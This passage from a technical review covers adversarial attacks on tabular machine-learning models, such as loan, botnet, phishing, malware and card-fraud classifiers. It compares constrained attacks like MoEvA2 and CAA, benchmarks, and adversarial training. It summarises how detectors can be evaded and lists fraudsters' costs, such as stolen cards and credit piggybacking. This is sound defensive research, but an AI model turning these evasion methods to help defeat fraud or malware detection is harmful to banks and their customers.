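The attack repeatedly set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, and raised the number of accessed files, because training records with those values were mostly harmless. Changing three columns was enough to fool some models on more than 80% of the test records.

In a further experiment, Sheatsley and colleagues let the attack change only a random subset of the 41 original columns. Its success rate began to drop when the subset shrank to about 12 columns, and it was still just under 50% with five. They used the records that the model classified most confidently, which should be among the hardest to disguise.

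These rules were lenient, however. They tied each column only to the transport protocol, and the attack could change a column by any amount. Sheatsley's 2021 paper, which drew the opposite conclusion from some of the same data, also kept every altered record within the range of values seen for its class. This difference in rules may explain much of the disagreement between the two papers. It is also unclear whether a flood disguised as IRC traffic would still work as a flood, and the 2020 paper acknowledges that this is hard to check on such old data.

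### Subtracting a penalty for broken rules

Both of these attacks depend on knowledge of a particular domain. For their 2021 framework, Simonetto and colleagues wanted attacks that would work on any table once someone had written down its rules. Their first, C-PGD, changes what PGD maximises:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \mathrm{penalty}(x+\delta, \omega)$$

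The penalty for a rule is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation. For an equation, it is the absolute difference between the two sides, so the loan of 9,500 with an instalment of 332.14 has a penalty of 16.60 (before any rescaling). For "$a$ must not exceed $b$", it is $\max(0, a-b)$. When several rules must all hold, their penalties are added, and when at least one must hold, the smallest penalty is used.

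In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues give an example from LCLD. A loan must run for 36 or 60 months, and the borrower's open accounts cannot outnumber the total. With $T$ for the term, the penalty is

$$\min(|T-36|,\,|T-60|) + \max(0,\ \text{open} - \text{total})$$

A term of 40 months with 12 open accounts out of a total of 10 gives $4 + 2 = 6$. C-PGD can follow the gradient to lower this sum by moving the term towards 36 and reducing the number of open accounts.

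On the LCLD network, where PGD had produced no valid records, C-PGD produced valid records for 61.68% of the loans, fooled the network on 22.03% of the loans, and did both on 9.85%. On the CTU-13 network, C-PGD's penalties made none of the records valid and reduced the rate at which the attack fooled the network, regardless of validity, from PGD's 100% to 17.57%.

Simonetto and colleagues blame the number of rules. C-PGD adds the gradients of all the penalties to the gradient of the loss and follows the sign of the total in each column. With 360 rules, the gradients point in many directions, and some directly oppose one another. Suppose that in one column the loss contributes 0.3, one broken rule contributes 1 and another contributes −1. The two rules cancel, so C-PGD follows the loss and neither violation affects the step. If three broken rules each contribute −1 instead, the total is −2.7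 and the loss doesn't affect the direction. A step that repairs one rule can also break another that uses the same column.

Extra computing time didn't solve the problem. With 2,000 iterations, C-PGD reached 10.75% on LCLD and was still at zero on CTU-13.

### Evolving valid records

The second attack in the framework, MoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm that minimises three separate scores rather than their sum: the model's probability for the class the attacker wants to escape, the distance from the original record, and the total penalty for broken rules.

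MoEvA2 begins with many copies of the original, valid record. In each generation it combines pairs of candidates by swapping stretches of columns, then randomly changes values within each column's limits, leaving immutable columns alone. Selection favors candidates that no other candidate beats on all three scores. A candidate that satisfies every rule but does not yet fool the model can therefore survive alongside one that fools the model but breaks a rule, and their offspring may fool the model without breaking any rules. The algorithm needs the model's probability score but no gradients, so it also works on random forests.

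The table compares MoEvA2 with the unconstrained attacks from the same experiments (PGD on the neural networks, Papernot on the forests).

| Dataset | Model | Unconstrained, raw success | Unconstrained, valid success | MoEvA2, valid success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LCLD | neural network | 22.20% | 0% | 97.48% |
| CTU-13 | neural network | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| LCLD | random forest | 11.86% | 0% | 41.51% |
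| URL | random forest | 11.25% | 8.50% | 31.89% |
| Malware | random forest | 51.99% | 0% | 39.30% |
| CTU-13 | random forest | 13.02% | 0% | 5.41% |

On both neural networks, where PGD's success rate was zero, the constraint-aware attack succeeds almost every time with the same records, rules and distance limits. The rules therefore did not make these two networks safe.

A raw success rate can also understate a model's vulnerability, as it did for the LCLD network. PGD fooled the network on 22.20% of the loans without having to obey any rules, while MoEvA2 obeyed all of them and fooled it on 97.48%. Since $r^*$ cannot be smaller than $v^*$, an ideal unconstrained attack would have succeeded on at least 97.48%. So for at least 75% of the loans, a record within PGD's budget would have fooled the network, but PGD didn't find it. The raw rates for the LCLD and URL forests were also too low,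 though the Papernot attack works differently and has no distance limit.

MoEvA2's success rate depends on how many generations it runs. Against the LCLD loan network, it reached about 84% after 12 generations and 95.45% after 50. Against the CTU-13 botnet detector, it reached only 12.92% after 100 generations, then 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000. A tester who stopped at 100 generations, which was plenty for the loan network, would have concluded that the botnet detector withstood 87% of the attacks.

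### A faster gradient attack

Genetic algorithms are slow because they score thousands of candidates for each original record. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues therefore went back to C-PGD and asked why it was weak. They suspected four causes: its steps shrink on a fixed schedule, it doesn't track its progress, it doesn't check the rules between steps, and it always starts from the original record.

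The schedule looks especially harmful in short runs. It divides the step size by ten at seven points spread over the run, starting from a tenth of the budget. In the 2024 experiments all runs had ten iterations, so by the published formula the step shrank tenfold every time. If each update is as long as the step size, the whole run covers

$$0.1\epsilon + 0.01\epsilon + 0.001\epsilon + \dots \approx 0.11\epsilon$$

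or about a ninth of the distance the attack was allowed. This may be why C-PGD, which had some success on loans in 2021 with 1,000 iterations, had none in the later tests.

The replacement, CAPGD, starts with steps twice the size of the budget and halves them only when progress stalls. Each update carries over part of the previous one (momentum), which steadies the direction. After every step, CAPGD recalculates any column that an equation determines, such as the loan instalment. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, in case the first run gets stuck among invalid records.

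Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then runs MoEvA2 on the records for which CAPGD found no valid adversarial example.

Simonetto and colleagues tested the attacks on five kinds of neural network for tabular data. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, a technique from language models that weighs inputs against one another. RLN adjusts a separate regularization penalty for each weight, STG learns gates that switch columns on or off, and VIME trains on unlabelled records before labelled ones. The table gives their robust accuracy on the unpaid loans in LCLD under attacks with a Euclidean budget of 0.5.

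| Network | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |

A tester who used only C-PGD, an attack that accounts for the constraints, would have found all five networks perfectly robust. RLN scores 68.3% with or without C-PGD, but CAPGD, which also follows gradients, reduces its score to 0.2%. An attack can evidently account for the constraints and still be too weak to show whether a model is robust.

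The results on the phishing data were similar. C-PGD left robust accuracy between 88.5% and 93.3%, and CAA lowered it to between 8.9% and 58.0%. WiDS is a set of hospital records, with 186 columns and 30 relationships, for predicting whether intensive-care patients survive. On WiDS, CAA left robust accuracy between 5.3% and 63.8%.

Simonetto and colleagues removed the improvements one at a time to find out which ones mattered. Without the repair step, TabNet's robust accuracy on LCLD was 30.4% instead of 6.3%, and VIME's was 17.9% instead of 2.6%. On the phishing and hospital data, removing the repair step made no measurable difference, probably because few or none of their rules are equations. The adaptive step size helped on all three datasets.

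CAPGD and MoEvA2 also succeed on different records. In a comparison of three attacks across all the data, CAPGD was the only one to succeed on 477 of the original records, and MoEvA2 was the only one to succeed on 953. Testing with either attack alone would therefore have made the models look safer than they are. CAA was also up to five times faster than MoEvA2 alone, because the slow MoEvA2 search had fewer records left to work on.

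Even CAA's figures can overstate a model's robustness. STG's robust accuracy on LCLD rose from 38.5% with a budget of 1.0 to 48.9% with a budget of 5.0. The larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does, so the increase must come from the attack performing worse. Simonetto and colleagues warn that large budgets can produce invalid records when boundaries and relationships conflict.

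TabTransformer's robust accuracy on LCLD also rose, from 7.9% to 10.5%, when MoEvA2 ran ten times longer. The algorithm can keep only a limited number of candidates and sometimes discards a successful one to improve on its other objectives. With a population ten times larger, the success rate rose steadily with the number of generations, but the attack took 3.4 times as long to run.

### Models that the attacks did not break

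MoEvA2 was much less successful against random forests than against neural networks. Its valid success rate ranged from 41.51% on loans to 5.41% on botnet traffic (21 of 389 records). The rules did little to limit the attack on the botnet forest, because MoEvA2 found a valid record within budget for every original. The forest still classified almost all of these records as botnet traffic. Even when validity was disregarded, MoEvA2 succeeded on only 7.62% of records.

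Against the malware forest, MoEvA2 found valid records for all the programs and misclassified records for all of them, but it found a record that was both valid and misclassified for only 39.30%. The attack ran for 100 generations on data with 24,222 columns, so a longer search might have succeeded more often.

A forest may also be a difficult target for this kind of search. Its score changes only when a column crosses a threshold in one of the trees, so many candidates have the same score and the search can't use it to identify which is closest to success. Chernikova and Oprea got better results by creating valid records against a neural network and trying them on a random forest trained for the same task. Between 51.7% and 94.8% of the records also fooled the forest, with the highest figure for models trained on 50 benign domains for every malicious one. A forest that withstands a direct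 search is therefore not necessarily safe, although they used a different dataset and the most easily fooled models were also less accurate.

The other exceptions come from CTU-13. CAPGD failed there against all five networks, so the attack's outcome depended on MoEvA2 alone. Simonetto and colleagues varied the length of MoEvA2's search and measured the share of botnet records that each network still detected.

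| Network | No attack | 50 iterations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabNet | 96.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 76.0% | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 95.8% | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

At the standard setting of 100 attack iterations, RLN looks almost as robust as TabTransformer and STG. At 1,000 iterations, RLN detects none of the attacks, while the other two are almost as robust as before.

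STG's resistance probably comes partly from the network itself. It had the highest robust accuracy under CAA on the loan, phishing and hospital data, and tied with TabTransformer for the highest on CTU-13. STG cannot have resisted MoEvA2 merely by having gradients that are hard to follow, because MoEvA2 uses no gradients. STG may be resistant because its gates switch off many columns. A botnet detector that relied mainly on the 324 columns an attacker cannot change would be hard to fool with any attack. On the phishing data, however, a budget of 5.0 reduced STG's robust accuracy to zero.

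A detector can also score well on this measure by labelling nearly everything as botnet traffic. On the *Tabular Bench* leaderboard, an STG variant trained on attacked and synthetic records catches 98.3% of botnet records under CAA, but only 1.3% of the records it flags are botnet traffic. The ordinary STG model catches 95.3% of botnet records with or without the attack, and 98.2% of the records it flags are botnet traffic.

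Some doubt remains about both exceptions because Simonetto and colleagues tested TabTransformer and STG with a larger distance limit and with a longer search, but never with both together. Their 2024 experiments normally allowed a Euclidean change of 0.5 on CTU-13, an eighth of the 4.0 they used in 2021. When they raised the limit to 5.0, TabTransformer fell to 86.5% and STG stayed at 95.3%, but the search ran for only 100 iterations. That may have been too short, since RLN also stayed at 94.0% in that test and dropped to zero when the search was longer.

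## The case for keeping unconstrained attacks as a conservative test

A longer search with a larger budget might still break TabTransformer and STG on the botnet data. No number of failed attacks can rule that out, but a proof could. The main argument for unconstrained testing is that such a proof doesn't need the domain constraints. If no change within the budget fools a model, no valid change does either, so the tester doesn't have to write down 360 rules for network traffic or worry about missing one.

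### The subset argument

Let $B(x)$ be the set of all changes to a record $x$ within the perturbation budget, and $\Delta(x)$, as before, the set of changes within the budget that also leave the record valid. Since $\Delta(x)$ is a subset of $B(x)$,

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in B(x)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

A valid change can therefore never raise the model's loss by more than the worst change in $B(x)$. If the model classifies $x+\delta$ correctly for every $\delta$ in $B(x)$, it also does so for every $\delta$ in $\Delta(x)$. This guarantee doesn't depend on what the rules are, so it holds even if they contain a mistake.

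The argument extends to real objects, such as payments and websites. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) proves that an attacker can fool a classifier with a real object only if some change to the object's columns would fool it. The reverse is not true, because there may be no real object with the altered values. A model that withstands every change to the columns within the budget therefore withstands every real object whose columns stay within that budget.

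A linear model's score is a weighted sum of the columns, with weights $w_i$, so an attacker who can change each column by at most $\epsilon$ can move the score by at most $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. This proves that a record whose score is further than that from the decision threshold is safe.

The same example shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose a risk score gives the loan amount a weight of −4 and the instalment a weight of 5, with both columns rescaled as before (40,000 and 1,600 become 1). The signs are plausible because a high instalment on a small loan means a high interest rate. With a budget of 0.1 per column, an unconstrained attack can turn a loan of 10,000 with an instalment of 332.14 into a loan of 14,000 with an instalment of 172.14. This lowers the score by 0.9, but the borrower would repay only 6,197 of the 14,000 over 36 months. If the rate and term are fixed, the best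 valid change is to cut the loan to 6,000 and the instalment to 199.28, which lowers the score by about 0.015.

A loan that scores 1.0 above the rejection threshold passes the unconstrained test and is certainly safe. A loan that scores 0.5 above it fails, although no valid change comes close to getting it accepted. The tester can't determine from the inequality how much the test overstates a given model's vulnerability.

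### When a pass is not a guarantee

The guarantee requires a proof or a perfect search, and PGD provides neither. Its raw success rate can even fall below the valid success rate of a better attack. On the LCLD network, PGD's raw rate was 22.20%, lower than MoEvA2's valid rate, so a tester who treated PGD's rate as the worst case would have badly underestimated the risk.

*TabularBench* compares robustness to unconstrained attacks with robustness to attacks that obey the data's constraints across many networks. It finds no relation between the two among networks with ordinary training. For these networks, an unconstrained attack would be a poor guide even to which of two is safer. After adversarial training with extra synthetic data, a linear relation appears for STG, TabTransformer and VIME, but not for RLN or TabNet.

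The guarantee also covers only changes within the tested budget, measured by the same distance. A borrower who halves the requested loan has no reason to limit how far the record moves in feature space. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that such a limit matters less for attackers who alter real objects.

### Training on records that could not exist

Unconstrained attacks may also be useful for defence. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues proposed, looks for the model parameters that minimise the average worst-case loss:

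$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in B(x)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

In each round, PGD searches for the change to a record that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered record. By the subset argument, the true maximum is an upper bound on the loss that any valid change can cause, so lowering it would also protect the model from valid attacks. But PGD may not find the maximum, so the loss that training lowers may not be an upper bound. Only experiments can show whether the protection carries over.

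In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on unrealistic examples protects models against realistic attacks. They were interested because unrealistic examples are much faster to generate. PGD altered a malware record in 0.002 seconds, while AIMED, a realistic attack that modifies the program file itself, took 45.3 seconds. They trained some models on realistic examples and others on the same number of unrealistic ones, then tested all of them with the realistic attack.

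For text, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which swaps characters ("pKorly executed comedy"). The realistic one was TextFooler, which substitutes similar words ("faintly executed comedy"). A spelling and grammar checker caught 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and 7.31% of TextFooler's. For botnet traffic, they compared PGD with FENCE on three botnet families from CTU-13. None of PGD's records satisfied the rules, and all of FENCE's did. For malware, they retrained a random forest on 1,500 altered programs per attack and tested it with AIMED. AIMED runs each altered program in a sandbox to check that the program still works.

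The table gives the accuracy of each model under the realistic attack (TextFooler, FENCE or AIMED).

| Task | No hardening | Hardened on unrealistic examples | Hardened on realistic examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text: film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Text: offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| Text: news topics | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Botnet: Neris | 0.00% | 100% | 100% |
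| Botnet: Rbot | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

PGD training protected all three botnet detectors completely and reduced their ordinary performance less than FENCE training did. On Virut, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.79 with PGD and to 0.72 with FENCE. The paper's text gives slightly lower robustness figures for the detectors, including 99.70%, but the conclusion is the same. The Rbot result means little because that detector had an AUC of only 0.64 before any attack. The hardened detectors were also tested only against FENCE, which follows gradients, and a genetic search might have succeeded where FENCE failed.

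Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing where the attacks move the records. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, to measure whether two attacks push a record in the same direction. They also divided the distance each attack moved a record by the distance to the nearest real record of the target class, and called the result aggressiveness.

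On the botnet data, PGD and FENCE changed records in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.88 and 0.97. Both changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 more than any other column. PGD's records were impossible, but training on them kept the detectors from relying on the column that a realistic attacker would exploit. FENCE moved Neris and Virut records about four times as far as PGD did, so moving records in the same direction may matter more than moving them the same distance.

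The text attacks also had similar directions, with similarities of 0.89 and 0.92, but DeepWordBug's examples were concentrated in a few areas while TextFooler's were spread more widely. Quadrupling the number of DeepWordBug examples did not eliminate the difference.

On malware, the similarity between PGD and AIMED was only 0.39, and average aggressiveness was 0.02 for PGD and 42.26 for AIMED. AIMED therefore made changes far outside the region PGD explored, where the subset argument gives no guarantee. AIMED's average may exaggerate the typical distance, however. The paper lists a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED and 629.34 for MoEvA2, whose mean is 0.02. These two entries were probably swapped, in which case a few extreme files dominate AIMED's average.

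Training on valid records did not improve accuracy under AIMED. All of MoEvA2's malware records satisfied the rules that the researchers checked, but accuracy after training on them was 75.75%, slightly below the original 76.25%. Increasing the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference for PGD or MoEvA2.

### PGD-trained networks against CAA

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues tested the same defence more harshly. They trained their five networks on PGD examples and attacked them with CAA, which combines a gradient attack with a genetic search. The table shows the percentage robust accuracy without and with adversarial training.

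| Network | LCLD | URL | WiDS | CTU-13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabTransformer | 7.9 → 70.3 | 8.9 → 56.7 | 45.9 → 65.1 | 95.3 → 95.3 |
| RLN | 0.0 → 63.0 | 10.8 → 56.2 | 60.9 → 66.6 | 94.0 → 97.1 |
| VIME | 2.4 → 10.4 | 49.5 → 69.8 | 50.3 → 52.1 | 40.8 → 94.0 |
| STG | 53.6 → 12.1 | 58.0 → 90.0 | 63.8 → 45.2 | 95.3 → 95.1 |
| TabNet | 0.4 → 0.0 | 11.0 → 91.8 | 5.3 → 58.4 | 0.0 → 0.2 |

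The best evidence for the defence is RLN on the loan data. Its robust accuracy rose from 0.0% to 63.0%, and its accuracy on unaltered unpaid loans rose slightly, from 68.3% to 69.5%. The additional results in *TabularBench* show that it did not do this by rejecting many more borrowers, since the share of flagged loans that went unpaid fell only from 31.8% to 30.9%.

VIME gained little from the same training on the loan and hospital data, although its accuracy without an attack stayed about the same. It gained 53.2 points on botnet traffic, but that figure comes from a search of 100 iterations. A search of that length was too short to break the ordinary RLN network, so a longer one might reduce VIME's gain.

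For some STG and TabNet models, the training damaged accuracy even without an attack. STG's accuracy on unpaid loans fell from 66.4% to 15.6%, and TabNet's fell to 0.0% on loans and 0.2% on botnet traffic. These figures cover only the class an attacker wants to escape, so a model that labels almost everything as harmless scores close to zero. TabNet's AUC on CTU-13 fell only from 0.996 to 0.978, so the model still ranked botnet traffic above ordinary traffic but gave nearly all the botnet traffic a score below the threshold. A new threshold might restore much of the lost accuracy, but the robust accuracy would then need retesting.

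The reverse shift makes a model look more robust than it is. TabNet's 91.8% is the highest figure in the URL column, but after the training only 62.6% of the addresses it flagged were phishing. Since half of the addresses in the data are legitimate, the model must have been flagging about 59% of the legitimate ones. STG reached 90.0% with a smaller rise in false alarms, from about 9% to 22% of legitimate addresses.

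The protection can also disappear if attacks exceed the tested budget. When *TabularBench* raised the Euclidean distance limit for the phishing data from 0.5 to 5, the adversarially trained TabNet's robust accuracy dropped to 0%.

### A benchmark that scores closeness instead of validity

Researchers still use unconstrained attacks as a general test of tabular models. In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) ran five of them on four models and 11 datasets, with random noise as a baseline. The attacks were PGD, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues (FGSM), its repeated version (BIM), the Carlini and Wagner attack, and DeepFool, which searches for the shortest route across the decision boundary. He, Ouyang and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge of the model, on the grounds that this gives an upper bound on vulnerability.

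They score each attack by its raw success rate and by how close the altered records stay to the original data. Closeness has four parts: the distance moved, the number of columns changed, the size of the changes relative to each column's usual spread, and the share of records that count as outliers. The outlier test uses the Mahalanobis distance,

$$\sqrt{(x' - x)\,V^{-1}\,(x' - x)^{T}}$$

where $x'$ is the altered record and $V$ the covariance matrix of the data. It is the only one of the four measures that considers how columns vary together. If loans and instalments normally rise together, raising one and lowering the other produces a large distance. The measure can't confirm that an instalment is correct, however, and it also penalises valid records that are merely unusual.

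On the COMPAS criminal-justice data, all the records altered by FGSM, BIM and PGD were outliers, compared with 6–9% of those altered by the Carlini and Wagner attack. DeepFool had the best overall balance between success and closeness. An attacker might still be unable to use DeepFool's records, because none of the scores measures whether a record is valid.

*TabAttackBench* enforces a perturbation budget for the attacks that take one. It scales numerical columns to between 0 and 1 and one-hot encodes the categories, but it describes no step that keeps the encoding intact, freezes immutable columns or enforces relationships between columns. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, listed seven properties of a good attack, including immutability, feasible values and consistency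 between columns. The researchers judged those three only through individual examples, and they left out FENCE because their public datasets lacked the domain knowledge it needs. The benchmark keeps the four properties that a program can calculate from the data alone.

The Adult income data has eight categorical columns, which become 99 after encoding. Two valid records can differ in at most 16 of the 99, because changing a category switches one column off and another on. PGD changed about half of the 99, so its outputs were not valid records. Its random starting point is a simpler explanation for this than the one He and colleagues give, which is that PGD can navigate discrete categories. The random shifts push about half of the 0s and 1s outside the permitted range, where clipping restores them, and turn the other half into fractions.

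The benchmark also includes a clear case where an unconstrained attack failed as an upper bound. As the budget grew, BIM's success rate against the FTTransformer network fell from about 35% to almost zero on breast-cancer data, and from 100% to about 40% on particle-physics data. A larger budget still allows every smaller change, so the network cannot have become safer. He et al. traced the decline to BIM's step size. When they cut it from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of iterations to 20, the success rate stayed high at every budget.

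## The case that valid columns are not yet a realistic attacker

A record can satisfy every rule in a dataset even if no attacker could realistically produce it. FENCE, for example, found a valid disguise for a malicious domain, but the domain's owner would have had to wait about nine years to use it. Some researchers conclude that the success rate of valid attacks measures a threat no better than the raw success rate does. They start instead from a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has.

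The objection applies to PGD and MoEvA2, since both search for a row of numbers within some distance of the original row. A fraudster is instead limited by things like the price of a stolen card or the number of attempts they can make before someone notices.

### Control over the columns

A borrower can claim a higher income if the lender doesn't check it, but can't claim a cleaner credit-bureau file, so attack papers usually freeze some columns. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani et al., 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives two reasons for freezing a column: nobody can change it, as with a date of birth, or changing it would cost too much. The second reason depends on the attacker, because a change that is too expensive for someone who wants a small loan may be worth it to a fraud ring.

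If a defender knew which columns an attacker could change, the simplest defence would be a model that ignores them. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) measured how much accuracy such a model would lose on three datasets.

| Dataset | What the attacker can change | Accuracy, all columns | Accuracy, fixed columns only | Accuracy, guessing |
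| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TwitterBot: 3,400 accounts, human or bot | likes, retweets, posts, replies | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| IEEE-CIS: 600,000 payments | card type, email domain, device type | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| HomeCredit: 300,000 loan applicants | 28 of 33 columns | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

The defence barely reduces accuracy on the Twitter data. On the home loans data it leaves a model that is little better than guessing, because Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change nearly everything, including education, family status and outside credit scores. They could allow so many changes because they assigned a cost to each one.

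### The price of a change

Kireev and colleagues replace the limit on distance with a limit on spending. If $c_i$ is the price of changing column $i$, the attacker looks for a possible record $x'$ such that

$$F(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad c(x, x') = \sum_i c_i(x_i, x'_i) \le \varepsilon$$

where $F$ is the model's decision, $y$ the true class, and $\varepsilon$ is now a sum of money. For the card payments they put a change of device type at 10 cents, a new email domain at 20 cents and a different type of card at $20, roughly what a stolen card cost on American darknet markets. A loan applicant pays $1 for each extra dollar of income, $10 for a phone number, $100 to borrow the ownership of a car for a few weeks, and $1,000 for something like a fake diploma.

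Even the credit score has a price. In "piggybacking", a borrower pays someone with an excellent rating to share their credit. Kireev and colleagues assume that each round costs $10,000 and moves the score, which runs from 0 to 1, halfway to the maximum:

$$c(x, x') = 10{,}000 \cdot \log_2 \frac{1-x}{1-x'}$$

Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs as much as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95.

Distance can rank changes in nearly the opposite order from their monetary cost. Switching the device type costs 10 cents, but if a study codes categories as 0 and 1, it moves a record by $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, which is outside the Euclidean budget of 0.5 common in the attack papers. Raising the credit score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000 but moves the record by only 0.25.

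A spending limit still treats every success as equally valuable. Kireev and colleagues therefore define the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost, $u = g - c$, and study attackers who act only if $u$ reaches a minimum $\tau$. With $\tau = 0$, a fraudster would buy a new card to get a $200 payment through, but would change only the device and email address for a $15 payment.

Their attack starts from the original record and changes one column at a time, always choosing the change that moves the model's score furthest per dollar. Averaged over three kinds of model, it succeeded on 45.32% of the IEEE-CIS payments with a limit of $10 and on 56.57% with a limit of $30. An attacker with $10 can't afford a card, so all the successes at that limit came from changes worth 30 cents at most. (The paper also gives 68.20% for unlimited spending. All three changes together cost $20.30, so a limit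 of $30 already allows everything, and the higher figure is probably an error.)

The price made a much larger difference on the Twitter data. The attack succeeded on 80.24% of accounts with a limit of $1,000 each, but on only 21.63% when the cost could not exceed the gain. Nearly three quarters of the successes would have lost the attacker money. That result depends on the value of a bot account, which Kireev and colleagues effectively set at a dollar per follower.

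The attack's average profit on IEEE-CIS ranged from about $10 to $125 per payment, depending on the model. On HomeCredit it was between $400,000 and $600,000, because the calculation counts the whole loan as gain. With gains of that size, the cost of even two rounds of piggybacking hardly affects the decision to attack. Counting the whole loan makes sense for a fraudster who disappears with the money, but a borrower who plans to repay gains far less.

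The assumed attacker also affects which defence works. On HomeCredit, adversarial training against a fixed spending limit did little to stop attackers who weigh cost against gain, and at some settings it increased their profit. Training that let the simulated attacker spend more on larger loans worked better against them, and did about as well as the fixed-limit training against attackers with a fixed budget.

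Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that a defender has to guess the attacker's prices, but they note that guessing too low is safe, because a model that resists an attacker who pays little for changes also resists one who pays more for the same changes. This is the subset argument with money in place of distance, and it has the same weakness.

Their experiments also avoid columns that depend on one another and treat the rest as independent, so they don't test anything like the loan instalment formula. A realistic test of a loan model would need to include both the prices and the rules that link columns.

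### From an altered row to a real object

Even when every change to a row is within an attacker's means, the attacker may be unable to make a payment or a web page with those values. Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that the designer of an attack on real objects has to specify. The first is the set of available transformations, which are the edits the attacker can make. The second is the meaning that those edits must preserve. An altered phishing page, for example, still has to collect passwords. Third, the object must look plausible to a person who inspects it. Fourth, the attack must survive preprocessing, the routine clean-up of data before it reaches the model. Earlier researchers, for instance, had disguised Android malware by adding permissions that the program never used, but a simple check for unused permissions would remove them.

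Changing a single column can change a row's true class. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing a loan applicant from employed to unemployed, which makes the applicant a worse risk, so the lender would be right to refuse the loan. Kireev and colleagues don't require the true class to stay the same. They argue that an attacker who gets what they want within budget is a threat regardless.

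An edit to a real object usually changes more columns than the attacker intended. Let $x$ be the original row, $\delta$ the change that a feature-space attack recommends, and $T$ the edits that the attacker makes to the object $z$ in order to bring it about. The model then reads

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $\eta$ contains what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. A programmer who adds a harmless function to a malicious app also has to add the function's parameters and the libraries it needs, and the detector may read those too. Side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can raise or lower the risk score. If the recommended row was already the most convincing one possible, the real object can at best match it. Gurobi's repair of PGD's records, which undid every success, had a similar effect.

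In some cases a feature-space attack is already realistic. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that every successful feature-space attack corresponds to a real one if the attacker can edit the object to produce any permitted combination of column values. Images meet this condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately. Columns such as a payment's device type and email domain roughly meet it too. An attacker can also restrict the search to such columns.

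A model can still look vulnerable when the attacker must produce a real object. Pierazzi and colleagues took working code from harmless Android apps and transplanted it into malicious ones. In tests using a collection of 170,000 apps, the altered apps evaded DREBIN, a detector that uses yes-or-no columns such as permissions, and a version of it hardened against such attacks. Each altered app took a few minutes to make.

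### One payment, many aggregates

In card fraud, the gap between a row and the object it describes can be large. The fraudster controls one payment, but the bank's model also uses totals and averages over many other payments, such as the number made on the card in the last 24 hours. Melo, Bravo and colleagues worked on this problem at Feedzai, a fraud detection company, in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023).

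An attack might raise a row's 24-hour payment count from 5 to 12. A check of types and ranges would accept the row, because 12 is a whole number and an ordinary value. But to produce that count, the fraudster would have to move seven other payments into the 24-hour window, which would change the totals for every group that contains those payments.

Melo and colleagues therefore change only what a fraudster can change and work out the consequences, some of which can be calculated exactly. If a card has spent 1,200 in the last hour, including the current payment of 100, then cutting the payment to 50 lowers the total to 1,150. Switching to another stolen card replaces all the card's details at once and resets its payment count to 1.

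Moving a payment in time is harder, because it changes which payments fall inside each window. Recomputing every total would be too slow, so they estimate the new values. For a busy merchant, they look up the average total at the new hour. For a single card, they use a model trained on examples of shifted payments, and they drop the totals it predicts badly. The altered rows are therefore close to what a real payment would produce, but some may still contain slightly inconsistent totals.

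They also interviewed fraud experts and gave each change a cost, on a scale where making every change to the fullest extent costs 100.

| Change | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Network address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
| New card number, same card details | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

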